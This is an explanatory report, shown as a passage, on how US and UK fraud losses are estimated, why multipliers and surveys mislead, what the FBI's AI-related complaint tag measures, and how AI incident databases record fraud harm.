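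The true reporting rate for large losses is almost certainly below 100 percent. Most of the cryptocurrency investment victims the FBI warned in 2025 did not yet know they were being defrauded, so they could not have reported it. The FBI also passes only some of its complaints to the FTC, so some large losses reported to the FBI are missing from the FTC's database.

The $196 billion isn't a firm upper limit either. The 6.7 percent is an average of three cases' rates, and pooling the victims in those cases gives 3.9 percent. At that rate, losses over $1,000 alone would come to about $323 billion. Pooling the small-loss cases gives a rate of 0.05 percent, which would scale $154 million up to about $290 billion, or over $1,000 a year for the average American adult from frauds of under $1,000 each. Those cases include millions of people who may never have noticed a $30 charge, so their pooled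 rate can't be right for fraud in general.

The FTC's higher total is sometimes presented as its best guess. In written testimony for AARP, Stokes (2026) told Congress that the amount stolen in 2024 was "more like $196 billion". The FTC calls its lower estimate very conservative, but it also warns that its figures are uncertain because little is known about how often people report large losses. The headline of Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026) mentions even higher estimates, "upwards of $500 billion annually", without saying which country they cover. If they covered only the United States, the average loss would be almost $1,900 per adult per year.

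### The estimate for people over 60

People over 60 reported losing $2.4 billion to fraud in 2024, and the FTC estimated their true losses at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion. Some of the difference is money that people did report, because the $2.4 billion excludes complaints made to the FBI, which groups ages differently, and reports that gave no age. The estimates include both.

The amount each step adds can be calculated from the FTC's percentages. Adding the FBI complaints that reach the FTC's database raises the reported figure to about $3.9 billion. The FTC then assumes that people who left out their age were as likely to be over 60 as those who gave it, and that they lost similar amounts, which raises the figure to about $5.4 billion. Only the remaining $4.7 billion of the lower estimate accounts for unreported losses, all of them under $10,000.

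The FTC's October 2026 report gives a little over $3 billion in reported losses for Americans 60 and older in 2025. News accounts of the report differ slightly on the lower estimate of true losses. Novak gives $13.5 billion, while Rijo, Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026) and Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) give $13.3 billion, which is probably correct. All four give $119.5 billion as the upper estimate, so the $0.2 billion difference hardly matters in a range more than $100 billion wide.

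Between 2024 and 2025, reported losses in this age group rose by about 25 percent, while the lower estimate rose by 32 percent and the upper estimate by 47 percent. The upper estimate rose fastest because it multiplies every large loss by about 15, and reports of large losses increased most.

Some of that increase may reflect more reporting instead of more fraud. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports that consumer watchdogs have seen people become more willing to report losses. If true losses stayed the same but the share of losses reported rose from 6.7 to 8 percent, reported losses would rise by 19 percent. An estimate that still assumed 6.7 percent would then show 19 percent more fraud.

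### A few reports carry most of the money

In 2025, 6 percent of older adults' loss reports described losses over $100,000, but these accounted for 70 percent of the money reported lost. These 6,769 reports averaged about $310,000, while the other 116,000 or so averaged under $8,000. According to Almazora, people over 60 reported six-figure losses at more than double the per-capita rate of younger adults.

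Large losses have also grown much faster than small ones. The table shows how many older adults reported losses of each size to the FTC.

| Size of loss | Reports in 2020 | Reports in 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 60,930 | 84,776 | 39% |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 6,965 | 19,679 | 183% |
| Over $100,000 | 1,136 | 5,125 | 351% |

The multiplier in the upper estimate amplifies any change in the number of reported losses over $100,000. If 100 more people had reported such a loss in 2025, reported losses would have risen by about $31 million and the upper estimate by more than $460 million. The FTC doesn't verify reports, so a single false claim of a $10 million loss would add about $149 million to the upper estimate.

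The upper estimate also implies many ruined or badly damaged retirements. If only 6.7 percent of older victims of six-figure fraud report it, the 6,769 reports represent about 101,000 people in one year, not counting victims who gave no age.

### Multiplying everything by 7.1

The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) estimates total losses by multiplying all reported losses by the same number, about 7.1. That number comes from the Justice Department's 2017 survey, in which about 14 percent of fraud victims told the police (1 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 7.1). People and firms reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, so the estimate is $148.2 billion. The federation calls this conservative because other studies have found reporting rates of 4 to 5 percent, which would mean multiplying by 20 to 25.

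The 14 percent is a share of victims, but the calculation uses it as a share of the money. The two shares can differ greatly if people who lose more are more likely to report, as in this invented example.

| Victims | Loss each | Share who report | Total lost | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | $100 | 10% | $90,000 | $9,000 |
| 100 | $10,000 | 50% | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| All 1,000 | | 14% | $1,090,000 | $509,000 |

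Here 14 percent of victims report, but their losses make up almost half of the total, so the correct multiplier for the reported $509,000 is 2.1. Multiplying by 7.1, the ratio of all victims to those who report, gives $3.6 million, more than three times the true loss.

The estimate may also be too low, because the survey asked whether victims had told the police, and someone who tells the local police may never file a complaint with the FBI's internet crime center. If few of them do, the FBI hears from much less than 14 percent of victims, and the multiplier should be higher than 7.1. Nobody knows which error is larger.

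The FBI's total also includes crimes that the survey did not cover. Business email compromise accounts for $3 billion of the reported losses, or $21.6 billion after applying the multiplier. But a survey of individuals can't show how often companies report fraud. A company's lawyers, insurers and auditors may insist on a report, or the company may keep quiet to protect its reputation.

### Why a bigger total from a survey may rest on one answer

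Victim surveys need no multiplier, but large losses are so rare that a survey may include only a few people who suffered one. Florêncio and Herley argued this in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), which found that one or two answers often supplied most of the estimated total. They calculated that one claimed loss of $50,000 in a survey of 1,000 people adds $10 billion to an estimate for 200 million adults.

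Such answers are also hard to check. Someone who mistakenly adds a zero to a loss can raise the total enormously, and nobody can report a loss below zero to balance it. Florêncio and Herley cite the FTC's 2006 survey of identity theft, in which two people's answers would have added $37 billion to the total, more than everyone else's losses combined.

Large samples reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Gallup interviewed 5,173 adults, so each represents about 51,600 people. One more respondent with a $500,000 loss would have added almost $26 billion to Gallup's $68 billion estimate.

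Even when everyone answers honestly, a survey can badly misestimate losses that are rare and large. Suppose that one adult in 5,000 loses $300,000 to fraud each year, or about $16 billion nationally. A random survey of 5,000 adults has a 37 percent chance of including none of these victims and missing the whole $16 billion. It has a 26 percent chance of including two or more, which would make its estimate at least twice the true amount. Only the remaining 37 percent of surveys would include exactly one victim and get this part of the total about right.

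Gallup's estimate is still useful as a check on the FTC's. The upper end of its 95 percent confidence interval for all adults in 2025 is $114 billion, which is less than the FTC's upper estimate for people over 60 alone. If losses of each size grew in proportion to the FTC's reported total between 2024 and 2025, Gallup's $68 billion would mean that people report about a third of the money lost in frauds of $10,000 or more, and $114 billion would mean about a sixth. Both shares are well above the 6.7 percent in the FTC's upper estimate, so that estimate is probably too high. But Gallup's survey can't rule it out, because surveys, like complaints, miss victims who don't know about the fraud or won't admit it.

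### Surveys, police and banks in England and Wales

Britain has better figures for comparison. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks a large sample of residents about crimes against them, estimated 4.2 million frauds in the year ending March 2025. Police records for the same period contained less than a third as many, even though they include cases that industry bodies pass on. The survey has found that fewer than one in seven frauds are reported to the police or Action Fraud. This is close to the 14 percent in the US survey and would give a similar multiplier for the number of frauds.

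Banks already know about many of the frauds missing from police records. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted about 3.3 million confirmed cases across the United Kingdom in 2024, with losses of about £1.17 billion. People whose card details are stolen call their bank, get a refund and have little reason to call the police as well. An estimate of hidden fraud made by multiplying police figures by seven would therefore include many cases that banks had recorded and refunded.

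The bank records are less complete for personalized fraud because they miss victims who paid in cash or never told their bank. Criminals tricked customers into making payments in fewer than 200,000 of the 3.3 million cases, but these cases accounted for about £450 million of the losses.

The comparison is also better evidence of the number of frauds than of the money lost. The survey's 4.2 million frauds include attempts that cost the victim nothing and losses that banks refunded in full, and its sample contains few people who lost their savings. The reporting rate for very large losses is therefore uncertain in Britain too, although the refund rules give victims of bank-transfer fraud a strong reason to report it.

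### The dispute over a national estimate

The US government has no total of its own. In April 2025 the GAO recommended that the FBI, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau produce a single estimate of how many people scams affect. It also asked them to agree on a definition of a scam, collect data in compatible ways and report how many scam complaints each receives.

Bagdoyan told Congress that an estimate would show the scale of the problem and that the agencies need a common definition to plan a joint response. The FBI accepted a separate recommendation to lead a national strategy against scams but rejected the recommendations for an estimate and a definition, mainly because it can't make agencies with different legal powers adopt its terms. The FTC neither agreed nor disagreed, though it later raised similar concerns. The consumer bureau said it would wait to see what the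 other two did before deciding. The GAO still stands by its recommendations.

The FBI's objection is a better argument against a shared definition than against an estimate. Agencies that enforce different laws need their own categories, but a national survey could use one set of questions without changing any agency's legal powers. The Consumer Federation of America still relies on the 2017 survey because it is the latest nationally representative measure of how often victims report fraud.

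If the agencies only combined their complaints under the GAO's proposal, they would remove duplicates but still not know the size of unreported losses, which is the largest uncertainty. Bagdoyan cites Australia, where a national anti-scam center combines data from government, police and industry, and reported losses fell by 13.1 percent between 2022 and 2023. The fall is encouraging, but reported losses can also fall because fewer victims report them.

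Measuring the reporting rate for large losses would do more to narrow the FTC's range. Raval's method would work if officials had lists of people who lost large sums. When police seize a fraud ring's records, they could check how many victims had complained before anyone contacted them. The FBI could do the same with the victims it finds through its warning operation, though it reaches many of them before they realize they need to report anything.

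### What one multiplier does to the victims' shares

Applying one multiplier to every group changes the total but not each group's share. People over 60 account for 46 percent of the losses in FBI complaints that gave an age, and they still account for 46 percent after the Consumer Federation of America multiplies every age group's losses by 7.1. The federation applies the same multiplier to every state and to complaints that mention AI. Its estimates run from $404 per household in Louisiana to $2,096 in Washington, DC, but the multiplier can't show whether people in Louisiana lose less or report less.

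Evidence on reporting rates shows that some groups leave a larger share of their losses unreported than others. Under the FTC's method, the estimated share of money lost to small frauds depends heavily on how often people report large ones.

| Size of loss | Share of reported money | Share in the lower estimate | Share in the higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 1% | 25% | 4% |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 6% | 38% | 6% |
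| $10,000 and over | 93% | 38% | 90% |

Frauds of under $10,000 make up only 7 percent of the money reported lost, but if people report all their large losses, these frauds make up more than 60 percent of the money actually lost. Multiplying all reported losses by the same number to account for underreporting would leave the share at 7 percent. People with little savings are more likely to be among the victims of these smaller frauds, because nobody can take $10,000 from someone who doesn't have it and can't borrow it.

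Older people's share of the losses is uncertain for the same reason. It is 32 percent in the FTC's lower estimate and 42 percent in the higher one. Older people may also be less likely to report a loss of a given size, in which case multiplying everyone's reported losses by the same number understates what older people lose. Bagdoyan cites a 2024 Justice Department study that found the same rate of fraud among people above and below 60, and adds that older victims are less likely to report.

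The error could be larger when comparing communities. Suppose people in two areas each report $10 million in losses, which is 10 percent of the money lost in the first area and 3.9 percent in the second. The true losses would be $100 million and $256 million, but a multiplier of 7.1 would give $71 million for both. Raval estimated the same relative gap between areas with no Black residents and areas with only Black residents, but he measured complaints, not dollars, and found a much smaller gap in his one impersonation case. His estimate therefore can't be used to set a separate multiplier for personalized fraud in the second area.

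## What do the figures for AI-enabled fraud measure?

In 2025 the FBI began to label complaints that mention artificial intelligence. It counted 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. That was 2.2 percent of the complaints it received that year and 4.3 percent of the losses. The count measures how often complaints mentioned AI, which may differ greatly from how often criminals used it.

### How the FBI applies the AI tag

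The FBI's "AI Related" tag covers complaints in which "information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The FBI uses the tag only for tracking, and a complaint must have a crime type before it can get the tag. The FBI does not say whether an analyst reads each account for such a reference or a program searches for words like "deepfake".

The FBI's complaint form does not seem to include a question about AI. The FBI's *Frequently Asked Questions* list the information requested as contact details, payments, email headers and an account of what happened. The Department of Justice's *Report Fraud to the FBI* (2026), a guide from its hotline for older victims, covers the form's seven steps and mentions no question about AI. Victims can therefore mention AI only in their own words, mainly in a description of up to 3,500 characters (about 600 words). The guide also advises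 that a long "narrative" of the scam is not helpful, because details of the payments and the scammer matter most. A victim who follows this advice may leave out that the voice sounded cloned.

The tag can also pick up fraud that involved no AI. Someone who put money into a fake "AI trading program" would naturally mention AI, even if a person wrote every message, and so would a victim who wrongly suspected that a voice was AI-generated. News coverage can miss this distinction. The PYMNTS headline *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* goes further than the article, which refers to complaints that contained references to AI.

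### Which frauds have the most tagged complaints?

The table compares tagged complaints with all complaints of the same type. The averages come from dividing the FBI's totals.

| Type of fraud | Share of complaints tagged | Share of losses tagged | Average loss, tagged | Average loss, not tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 6.0% | 7.3% | $145,000 | $117,000 |
| Employment | 2.8% | 3.5% | $18,000 | $15,000 |
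| Confidence and romance | 2.7% | 2.0% | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Tech support | 1.2% | 0.9% | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Government impersonation | 0.8% | 0.9% | $27,000 | $25,000 |
| Business email compromise | 0.5% | 1.0% | $224,000 | $122,000 |
| All complaints | 2.2% | 4.3% | $40,000 | $20,000 |

In the bottom row, the average loss in tagged complaints is twice that in the others, mostly because the mix of crimes differs. Investment fraud, which has very large losses, accounts for 71 percent of tagged losses and 41 percent of all losses. The gap therefore does not show that AI doubles what a criminal can take. Tagged complaints have higher average losses for some types of crime and lower ones for others. Romance and tech support victims who mentioned AI, for example, lost less on average than those who did not.

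Impersonation fraud has some of the lowest shares, although it is where cloned voices get the most attention. The FBI puts losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller may clone the voice of a relative supposedly in trouble, at over $5 million, but does not make clear whether that sum covers only complaints that mention AI. The sum is about 930 times the loss from Del Mastro's call.

The ranking may depend as much on which uses of AI victims can recognize as on how criminals use it. The FBI describes investment clubs that use AI-generated videos of celebrities and chief executives, and a victim can later learn from the news that such a video was fake. A victim called by a stranger claiming to be from the tax office has nothing to compare the voice with. Fake "AI trading" offers would also push up the investment share.

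The FBI reports that $632 million of the more than $8 billion in investment losses was tagged as involving AI, and concludes that many victims do not realize AI was used. The gap alone doesn't show this, because it would look the same if most of those frauds had used no AI. But the insiders' daily use of ChatGPT supports the FBI's conclusion, as does the failure of most participants in the WhatsApp trial to recognize an AI partner.

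If AI played some part in every investment fraud reported to the FBI, only about one complainant in 17 mentioned it. If AI played a part in a quarter of those frauds, about one in four of the victims it was used against mentioned it. The complaints fit both cases equally well. The share of frauds that involve AI also depends on what counts as AI-enabled. If a scammer uses a chatbot to correct the grammar of a message, the victim has nothing to notice.

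### Why the count can fall while AI fraud grows

Three things determine the number of tagged cases:

tagged cases = true cases × reporting rate × share who notice and mention AI

"True cases" are frauds in which criminals used AI. The reporting rate is low, as the evidence on silence showed. The last share could rise or fall quickly, because AI is getting harder to detect while people are hearing more about it. The numbers in the table are invented.

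| | True cases | Reporting rate | Notice and mention AI | Tagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10,000 | 5% | 40% | 200 |
| Later year, if AI gets more convincing | 20,000 | 5% | 15% | 150 |
| Later year, if publicity makes people suspicious | 10,000 | 5% | 60% | 300 |

In the second row, AI fraud doubles and the official count falls by a quarter. In the third row, the count rises by half although criminals did nothing new. The FBI provides some of that publicity. In September 2025 it released an infographic with the American Bankers Association's foundation on how to spot deepfake scams, and in December it warned the public about fake kidnappings that use altered photographs. Both warnings could increase the number of tagged complaints even if crime did not change.

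The FBI first used a tag for AI in 2025, so it has no trend yet. A rise or fall in the 2026 figures will be hard to interpret unless somebody has measured how often victims notice AI. Databases of AI incidents have the same weakness, since they include an incident only if someone recognized the AI.

If victims of AI fraud and of other fraud are equally likely to report, dividing tagged complaints by all complaints of the same type cancels out the reporting rate. The tagged share then equals the share of frauds that used AI multiplied by the share of AI fraud victims who mention AI when they report. The 6 percent for investment fraud would be a minimum for AI's share of reported cases, since some victims don't notice that AI was used.

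That minimum holds only if people who mention AI are right that it was used. Suppose that, alongside the 10,000 true cases in the starting year, there were 200,000 frauds without AI. If 5 percent of the victims of those frauds also reported them, and 1 percent of their reports wrongly mentioned AI, they would add 100 false cases to the 200 real ones, making a third of the tagged cases false.

### Would it help to ask victims about AI?

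The FBI could add a question to its form about whether the criminal used AI. This would catch victims who noticed it but did not think to mention it, but it would also collect many wrong guesses. In the voice experiment by Barrington and colleagues, listeners called 61 percent of cloned voices fake, but also 33 percent of real ones.

Suppose victims of fraudulent calls judge voices equally well, and 1,000 of them answer the new question. If 100 of the calls used cloned voices, 61 of those victims would answer yes, and so would 297 of the other 900, for a total of 358. If the number of cloned calls doubled to 200, the total would rise by only 8 percent, to 386.

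Statisticians can correct for this if they know the error rates exactly. But if victims became slightly more suspicious and called 36 percent of real voices fake instead of 33 percent, there would be 385 yes answers with only the original 100 cloned calls, almost the same total as after the doubling. Questions about facts would work better. A victim can usually tell the FBI whether the caller sounded like someone they know, whether that person was elsewhere at the time, and whether the criminal appeared on video.

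### Why do older people file fewer tagged complaints?

People over 60 filed 20 percent of all complaints to the FBI in 2025 but only 14 percent of those tagged as AI-related. They still had 39 percent of the losses in tagged complaints, compared with 37 percent of the losses in all complaints. Their average loss was $112,000 across 3,143 tagged complaints and $38,500 across all their complaints.

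People over 60 reported about the share of AI-tagged losses you would expect from the types of fraud involved. Investment fraud accounts for most of the tagged losses, and people over 60 reported 41 percent of investment fraud losses.

Older people's low share of AI-tagged complaints has several possible explanations. Criminals may use AI less against them, for example by relying on human callers. Older people may be less likely to recognize AI, or may describe a strange voice without using the term. The Justice Department guide for older people also advises against a long narrative, which may lead some to leave out details that point to AI. About 219,000 complaints of all kinds gave no age, and if people who mention AI skip that question more often, the older share would look too small.

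The mix of crimes does not explain this. If older people had mentioned AI as often as everyone else within each crime type, they would have filed about 20 percent of the AI-tagged complaints that list a crime type.

A gap in the FBI's tables may matter more. The tagged complaints listed by crime type add up to 13,496, with $799 million in losses, which leaves out 8,868 tagged complaints and about $95 million. The missing complaints may be ones labeled "No Lead Value", a label that appears in the FBI's figures for single states but not in its national tables. In Alabama, the label covers 1,128 complaints, or 11 percent, but only 72 of the 2,057 complaints from people over 60, or 3.5 percent. None of the Alabama complaints with this label has any losses, so it could explain the missing complaints but not the missing money. The FBI also warns that its classifications can change over time.

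If the missing complaints came mostly from younger people, they could account for the age gap. Nationally, 17 percent of older people's complaints of all kinds have no listed crime type, compared with 26 percent of everyone else's. If 17 percent of older people's tagged complaints also lack a type, then older people filed about 19 percent of the tagged complaints that have one, and the gap nearly disappears. If 40 percent lack a type, the rate for tagged complaints overall, the older share stays at 14 percent and the gap remains. The national tables don't show which rate is closer to the true one.

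In Alabama, people over 60 filed about the same share of AI-tagged complaints (38 of 191, or 20 percent) as of all complaints (21 percent). This is a small sample from one state, but the national pattern is at best weak evidence that criminals use AI less against older people.

### The $6.3 billion estimate

The Consumer Federation of America estimates that AI-enabled crime cost Americans $6.3 billion in 2025. It multiplied the $893 million in reported losses tagged as involving AI by its usual multiplier of 7.1. This adjusts for victims who never report, but not for those who reported the fraud without realizing that AI was involved.

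A second correction, for victims of AI fraud who didn't mention AI, could greatly increase the $6.3 billion estimate. If victims who mentioned AI accounted for 40 percent of losses to AI fraud, the total would be about $16 billion; at 15 percent, it would be about $42 billion. The share can't be lower than 4.3 percent on the federation's own assumptions, because losses to AI fraud would then exceed its $148 billion total for all online crime. The total could therefore be anywhere from $6.3 billion to $148 billion, because nobody has measured the share.

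Other errors inflate the estimate. The tagged losses include complaints that mention AI when the criminal used none, and crimes that have little to do with personalized fraud. In 2025 the FBI tagged 63 complaints about copyright and counterfeit goods, with $10.1 million in losses. Those 63 complaints account for 38 percent of all losses in that category, so one or two large claims probably make up most of the sum. The multiplier turns the $10.1 million into $72 million.

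The estimate is also easy to count twice. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), AI-enabled fraud "added" $6.3 billion to the national total. But the $148 billion already includes that amount, because the tagged complaints were among the complaints used to estimate the total.

### What security companies count

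Companies that sell protection against fraud also publish figures on AI. The Block's *AI adoption in crypto crime rose 40% over the past year* (2026) reports on an index from TRM Labs, a cryptocurrency-tracing company. The index rates the use of AI in cryptocurrency crime at 54 out of 100, with scammers leading the increase. TRM Labs also reports a surge in losses to deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of real people.

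TRM Labs describes its index as a composite measure of how deeply criminals have adopted AI, so the score depends on what the company includes and how much weight it gives each part. A score of 54 does not mean that 54 percent of crimes use AI, and a 40 percent rise in the score can't be converted into a number of victims or a sum of money.

Deepfake counts depend on who collects them. A company that checks customers' faces for banks counts only the fakes its software catches at those banks. If it signs up twice as many banks, its count could double with no change in crime. Many of these fakes are probably attempts to open accounts that criminals can use to move money. The count also leaves out phone calls that use cloned voices, because they don't go through a face check.

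TRM Labs argues that cryptocurrency is a reasonable guide to crime in general, because the same people use the same tactics whether or not they take payment in cryptocurrency, and the blockchain, the public record of transactions, shows what they do. But in the FBI's data for 2025, complaints that mention cryptocurrency made up 18 percent of the total and 54 percent of the losses. This suggests that the blockchain is a better guide to fraud against people who lose large sums than to fraud against the typical victim. It has no record of Del Mastro's four cash transfers, for example.

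### Following scammers' payments for AI

Chainalysis, another company that traces cryptocurrency, looks for scam operations that paid sellers of AI tools, so its method doesn't depend on victims noticing anything. Burns Koven (2026) explained the method to the Senate Aging Committee in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*. The sellers, many of them Chinese vendors on the messaging service Telegram, offer face-swapping software, deepfakes and language models. Operations that had visibly paid them took in an average of $3.2 million, compared with $719,000 for the others. INTERPOL's figure of 4.5 comes from these averages, which measure revenue and don't subtract what the operations spent.

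AI-linked operations also received about 35 payments a day, compared with about four for the others. Burns Koven takes this as a sign that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once.

The company's other comparisons suggest instead that larger operations are more likely to buy AI tools. Scam operations that bought phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for building fake websites, were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as ordinary ones. Those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. A kit is unlikely to multiply a scammer's income by several hundred. It is more likely that professional gangs buy kits, accounts and AI, while many of the other operations are tiny. The 4.5 figure would then mostly reflect the size of the operations that buy AI.

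The comparison group also contains users of AI. Burns Koven notes that many scammers pay for AI tools through ordinary channels, and the insiders' daily ChatGPT use would leave no trace on the blockchain. If AI does raise income, having these users in the comparison group makes its effect look smaller than it is. The size of the buyers makes the effect look larger, so nobody can tell from these averages how much AI itself contributes.

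Chainalysis's count of AI-linked scams works much like the FBI's tag. It equals the number of scams that use AI, multiplied by the share that buy AI tools with cryptocurrency, multiplied by the share of those purchases that Chainalysis can trace. The count rises if Chainalysis identifies more sellers and falls if scammers switch to free chatbots.

Blockchain totals also grow after publication, as companies link more addresses to crime. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the company's estimate of all illicit cryptocurrency in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year. In January 2026, Chainalysis put the total for scams in 2025 at $14 billion or more and expected it to pass $17 billion. Marrinan (2026) explains in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* that the tracing firms report only what they can establish with more than 99 percent accuracy, so they miss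 a great deal. Comparing the latest year with earlier ones is therefore misleading unless both totals have had the same time to be revised.

Because the blockchain records dates, Chainalysis could run a better test by comparing the change in each operation's income after its first payment to an AI seller with the change at similar operations that had not yet bought from one. This would remove differences in size that existed from the start. It would not fully settle whether AI tools raise income, since a gang might buy them because its business was already growing.

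### Better ways to measure AI's share

Seized computers and phones would give the most direct evidence. Chat logs and software accounts could show whether an AI wrote the messages, whether a worker approved each one, and how many conversations each worker kept up. Police could also match the victims in these records to complaints and see how many of the complaints mentioned AI. If a gang used AI with all 1,000 of its victims, and 50 complained, 5 of whom mentioned AI, the reporting rate would be 5 percent, and 10 percent of those who complained would have noticed and mentioned AI. A few such cases for each type of fraud would help researchers interpret the FBI's tag more than several more years of tagged complaints would. However, police may mostly catch the larger or more careless gangs, whose methods could be out of date.

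Researchers could use scam texts collected over many years to find when criminals' writing changed. They can't reliably tell whether AI wrote a particular message, but they could look for a shift across a large collection, such as fewer language errors or fewer messages that reuse the same wording. A sudden change in several languages at once, soon after a new AI model appeared, would be hard to explain unless criminals had adopted AI for writing. The change wouldn't show that they deceived more people, and the collection would leave out phone calls unless victims had recorded them.

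Decoy accounts, which waste scammers' time, could also measure how many scam conversations are automated. Researchers could test everyone who writes to a decoy in the same way, with sudden changes of language, questions at odd hours and requests that a person would find strange. If they held 400 conversations every three months and 10 percent seemed automated, the margin of error from sampling would be about 3 percentage points, small enough to detect a doubling of that share. This method would not rely on victims noticing automation. But it would cover only the criminals who approached the decoys, and a worker who used AI to draft replies would still look human. Researchers would also need new tests as AI improved.

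Holidays offer another test of whether scams are automated. Burns Koven reports that since about 2022, payments to romance-baiting scams have dropped noticeably during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday, after adjusting for the trend and the season. Chainalysis uses this to show that people in East and Southeast Asia run many of the scams. If AI took over the conversations, the drop should shrink, because software can keep running through the holiday. The drop could also shrink if gangs moved to countries without the holiday, so researchers would need to know where the gangs were.

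Comparing the growth of fraud in different languages could show how much extra fraud AI causes, as well as whether AI is spreading it. Suppose reported fraud grows by 60 percent in a language that AI models have just learned to handle well, and by 20 percent in a similar language that they still handle badly. If fraud would otherwise have grown equally in both, AI raised it in the first language by a third (1.6 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.33). The estimate depends on that assumption, and it would be wrong if reporting fraud became easier or harder for speakers of only one of the languages.

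The same method can be used to compare types of fraud. By automating conversation, AI should help criminals most in frauds that need a lot of talking, such as romance fraud, and least in the misuse of stolen card numbers, where the thief may never speak to the victim. The FBI's figures for people over 60 allow a rough comparison of this kind between 2024 and 2025.

| Type of fraud | Complaints in 2024 | Complaints in 2025 | Increase |
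|---|---|---|---|
| Government impersonation | 4,521 | 8,628 | 91% |
| Credit card and check fraud | 3,226 | 5,200 | 61% |
| Confidence and romance | 7,626 | 10,188 | 34% |
| Tech support | 16,777 | 21,334 | 27% |

Romance and tech support fraud, which depend on long conversations, grew more slowly than card and check fraud. Government impersonation grew fastest, but the mass text messages about unpaid tolls may account for part of that growth. On this evidence, AI had not yet caused a surge in the frauds where it should save the most labor, which fits the insiders' accounts of limited automation. The test is weak because it covers one age group over one year, depends on people's willingness to report, and would miss romance-baiting, which the FBI mostly counts as investment fraud. Complaints of investment fraud from people over 60 rose by 79 percent.

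## Whose harm does AI risk monitoring miss?

The FBI's AI tag is one of several records of harm from AI. Researchers and governments keep databases of AI incidents and publish risk assessments, and AI developers publish threat reports and safety frameworks. Most of the people who compile these rely on evidence such as news stories or a criminal's chat logs, so they cannot record a fraud that leaves none. Even when they record a case, they may leave out who the victim was.

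| Monitor | Where its information comes from | Does it cover fraud? | What it records about victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit | Public reports that editors review | Yes | Optional tags, such as "elderly scam victims" |
| Incident monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries | News stories | Yes, though not as a separate type of harm | Country and type of stakeholder |
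| Incident tracker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | The AI Incident Database | Yes, as a subcategory | How severe the harm was, but not who suffered it |
| Threat reports by OpenAI and Anthropic | Accounts the companies have investigated | Yes | Sometimes the targets' country, age group or sex |
| Developers' safety frameworks | Mainly tests of AI models | Mostly no | Nothing |
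| International AI Safety Report | Published research | Yes | Only what the research covers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own research and tests | Yes | No count of victims |

The published methods of the three incident databases do not mention victims' income or the language of the fraud.

### What a case needs to enter an incident database

Editors at the AI Incident Database work from public sources such as news stories, court filings and official notices. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), they check whether there was a specific event, whether it involved an identifiable AI system, whether the AI helped cause the harm, whether anyone was harmed or narrowly escaped harm, and whether at least one source supports the account.

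These rules suit fraud in some ways. They set no minimum loss, and an incident can begin when a criminal uses AI-generated material on someone, even if that person never pays. If a bank employee stops a victim from sending money after a voice-cloning call, the case counts as a "near harm".

The harder question for editors is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI. A call that imitates a daughter's voice easily qualifies as AI harm. A romance fraud in which a worker used ChatGPT to polish the messages might not, because the fraud could have gone ahead in clumsier English. The insiders from Southeast Asia reported using ChatGPT this way every day, so this test could exclude the most common use of AI in long frauds even when a journalist has documented it.

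The database records a study as an "issue" rather than an incident if it finds a pattern without identifying individual cases. A survey showing that criminals had used AI to defraud thousands of migrants would therefore add no incidents, while a news story about a single victim could add one.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the editors added to their database between May and July 2026. The largest group, with 27 incidents, covers scams, impersonation and the tools behind them. At that pace, the database would gain about 108 such records a year. That is roughly one for every 200 complaints that the FBI tagged as AI-related in 2025, even though the database covers the whole world.

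One of the 27 is probably Del Mastro's case. Its title describes a fake kidnapping call to a Bay Area mother, but dates it to 24 May, ten days after the call Del Mastro described to senators. The title also describes the daughter's voice as "reportedly" cloned with AI, although the voice's origin is still unclear.

The OECD's monitor currently gets all its cases from news articles. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models examine about 1,000 AI-related events a day, of which 10 to 30 qualify as incidents or hazards. Another model then writes each record from three articles, preferring leading outlets in each country. The OECD plans to accept direct submissions and add court rulings, which could bring in cases that journalists do not cover.

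The OECD defines AI incidents by four broad kinds of harm. Stolen savings would fall under harm to property, communities or the environment, the same category as a crashed car or a polluted river. The OECD's incident monitor gathers articles for only four days after an event, and later articles are likely to become separate events. A romance fraud reported at the arrest and again at the trial could therefore count twice.

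News coverage can also fall while harm grows, since an editor may run the first local story about a cloned voice but reject later ones. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes and finds that some receive a declining share of coverage.

MIT's AI incident tracker uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's records by cause, type of risk, severity and risk level under EU law, but adds no new cases (MIT AI Risk Repository, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation form one of 24 subcategories. In an earlier version (MIT AI Risk Repository, *AI Incident Tracker*), this subcategory held 329 of the 426 incidents that involved malicious actors.

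The tracker's severity ratings are a weak guide to who suffered most. In a test of the tracker's classifications, two reviewers with AI research backgrounds independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement score for severity was 0.31, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Because the reviewers agreed so little after reading the same reports, readers can't use the ratings to tell whether a poor victim's $900 loss did more damage than a rich victim's $50,000 loss.

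### What AI developers can see

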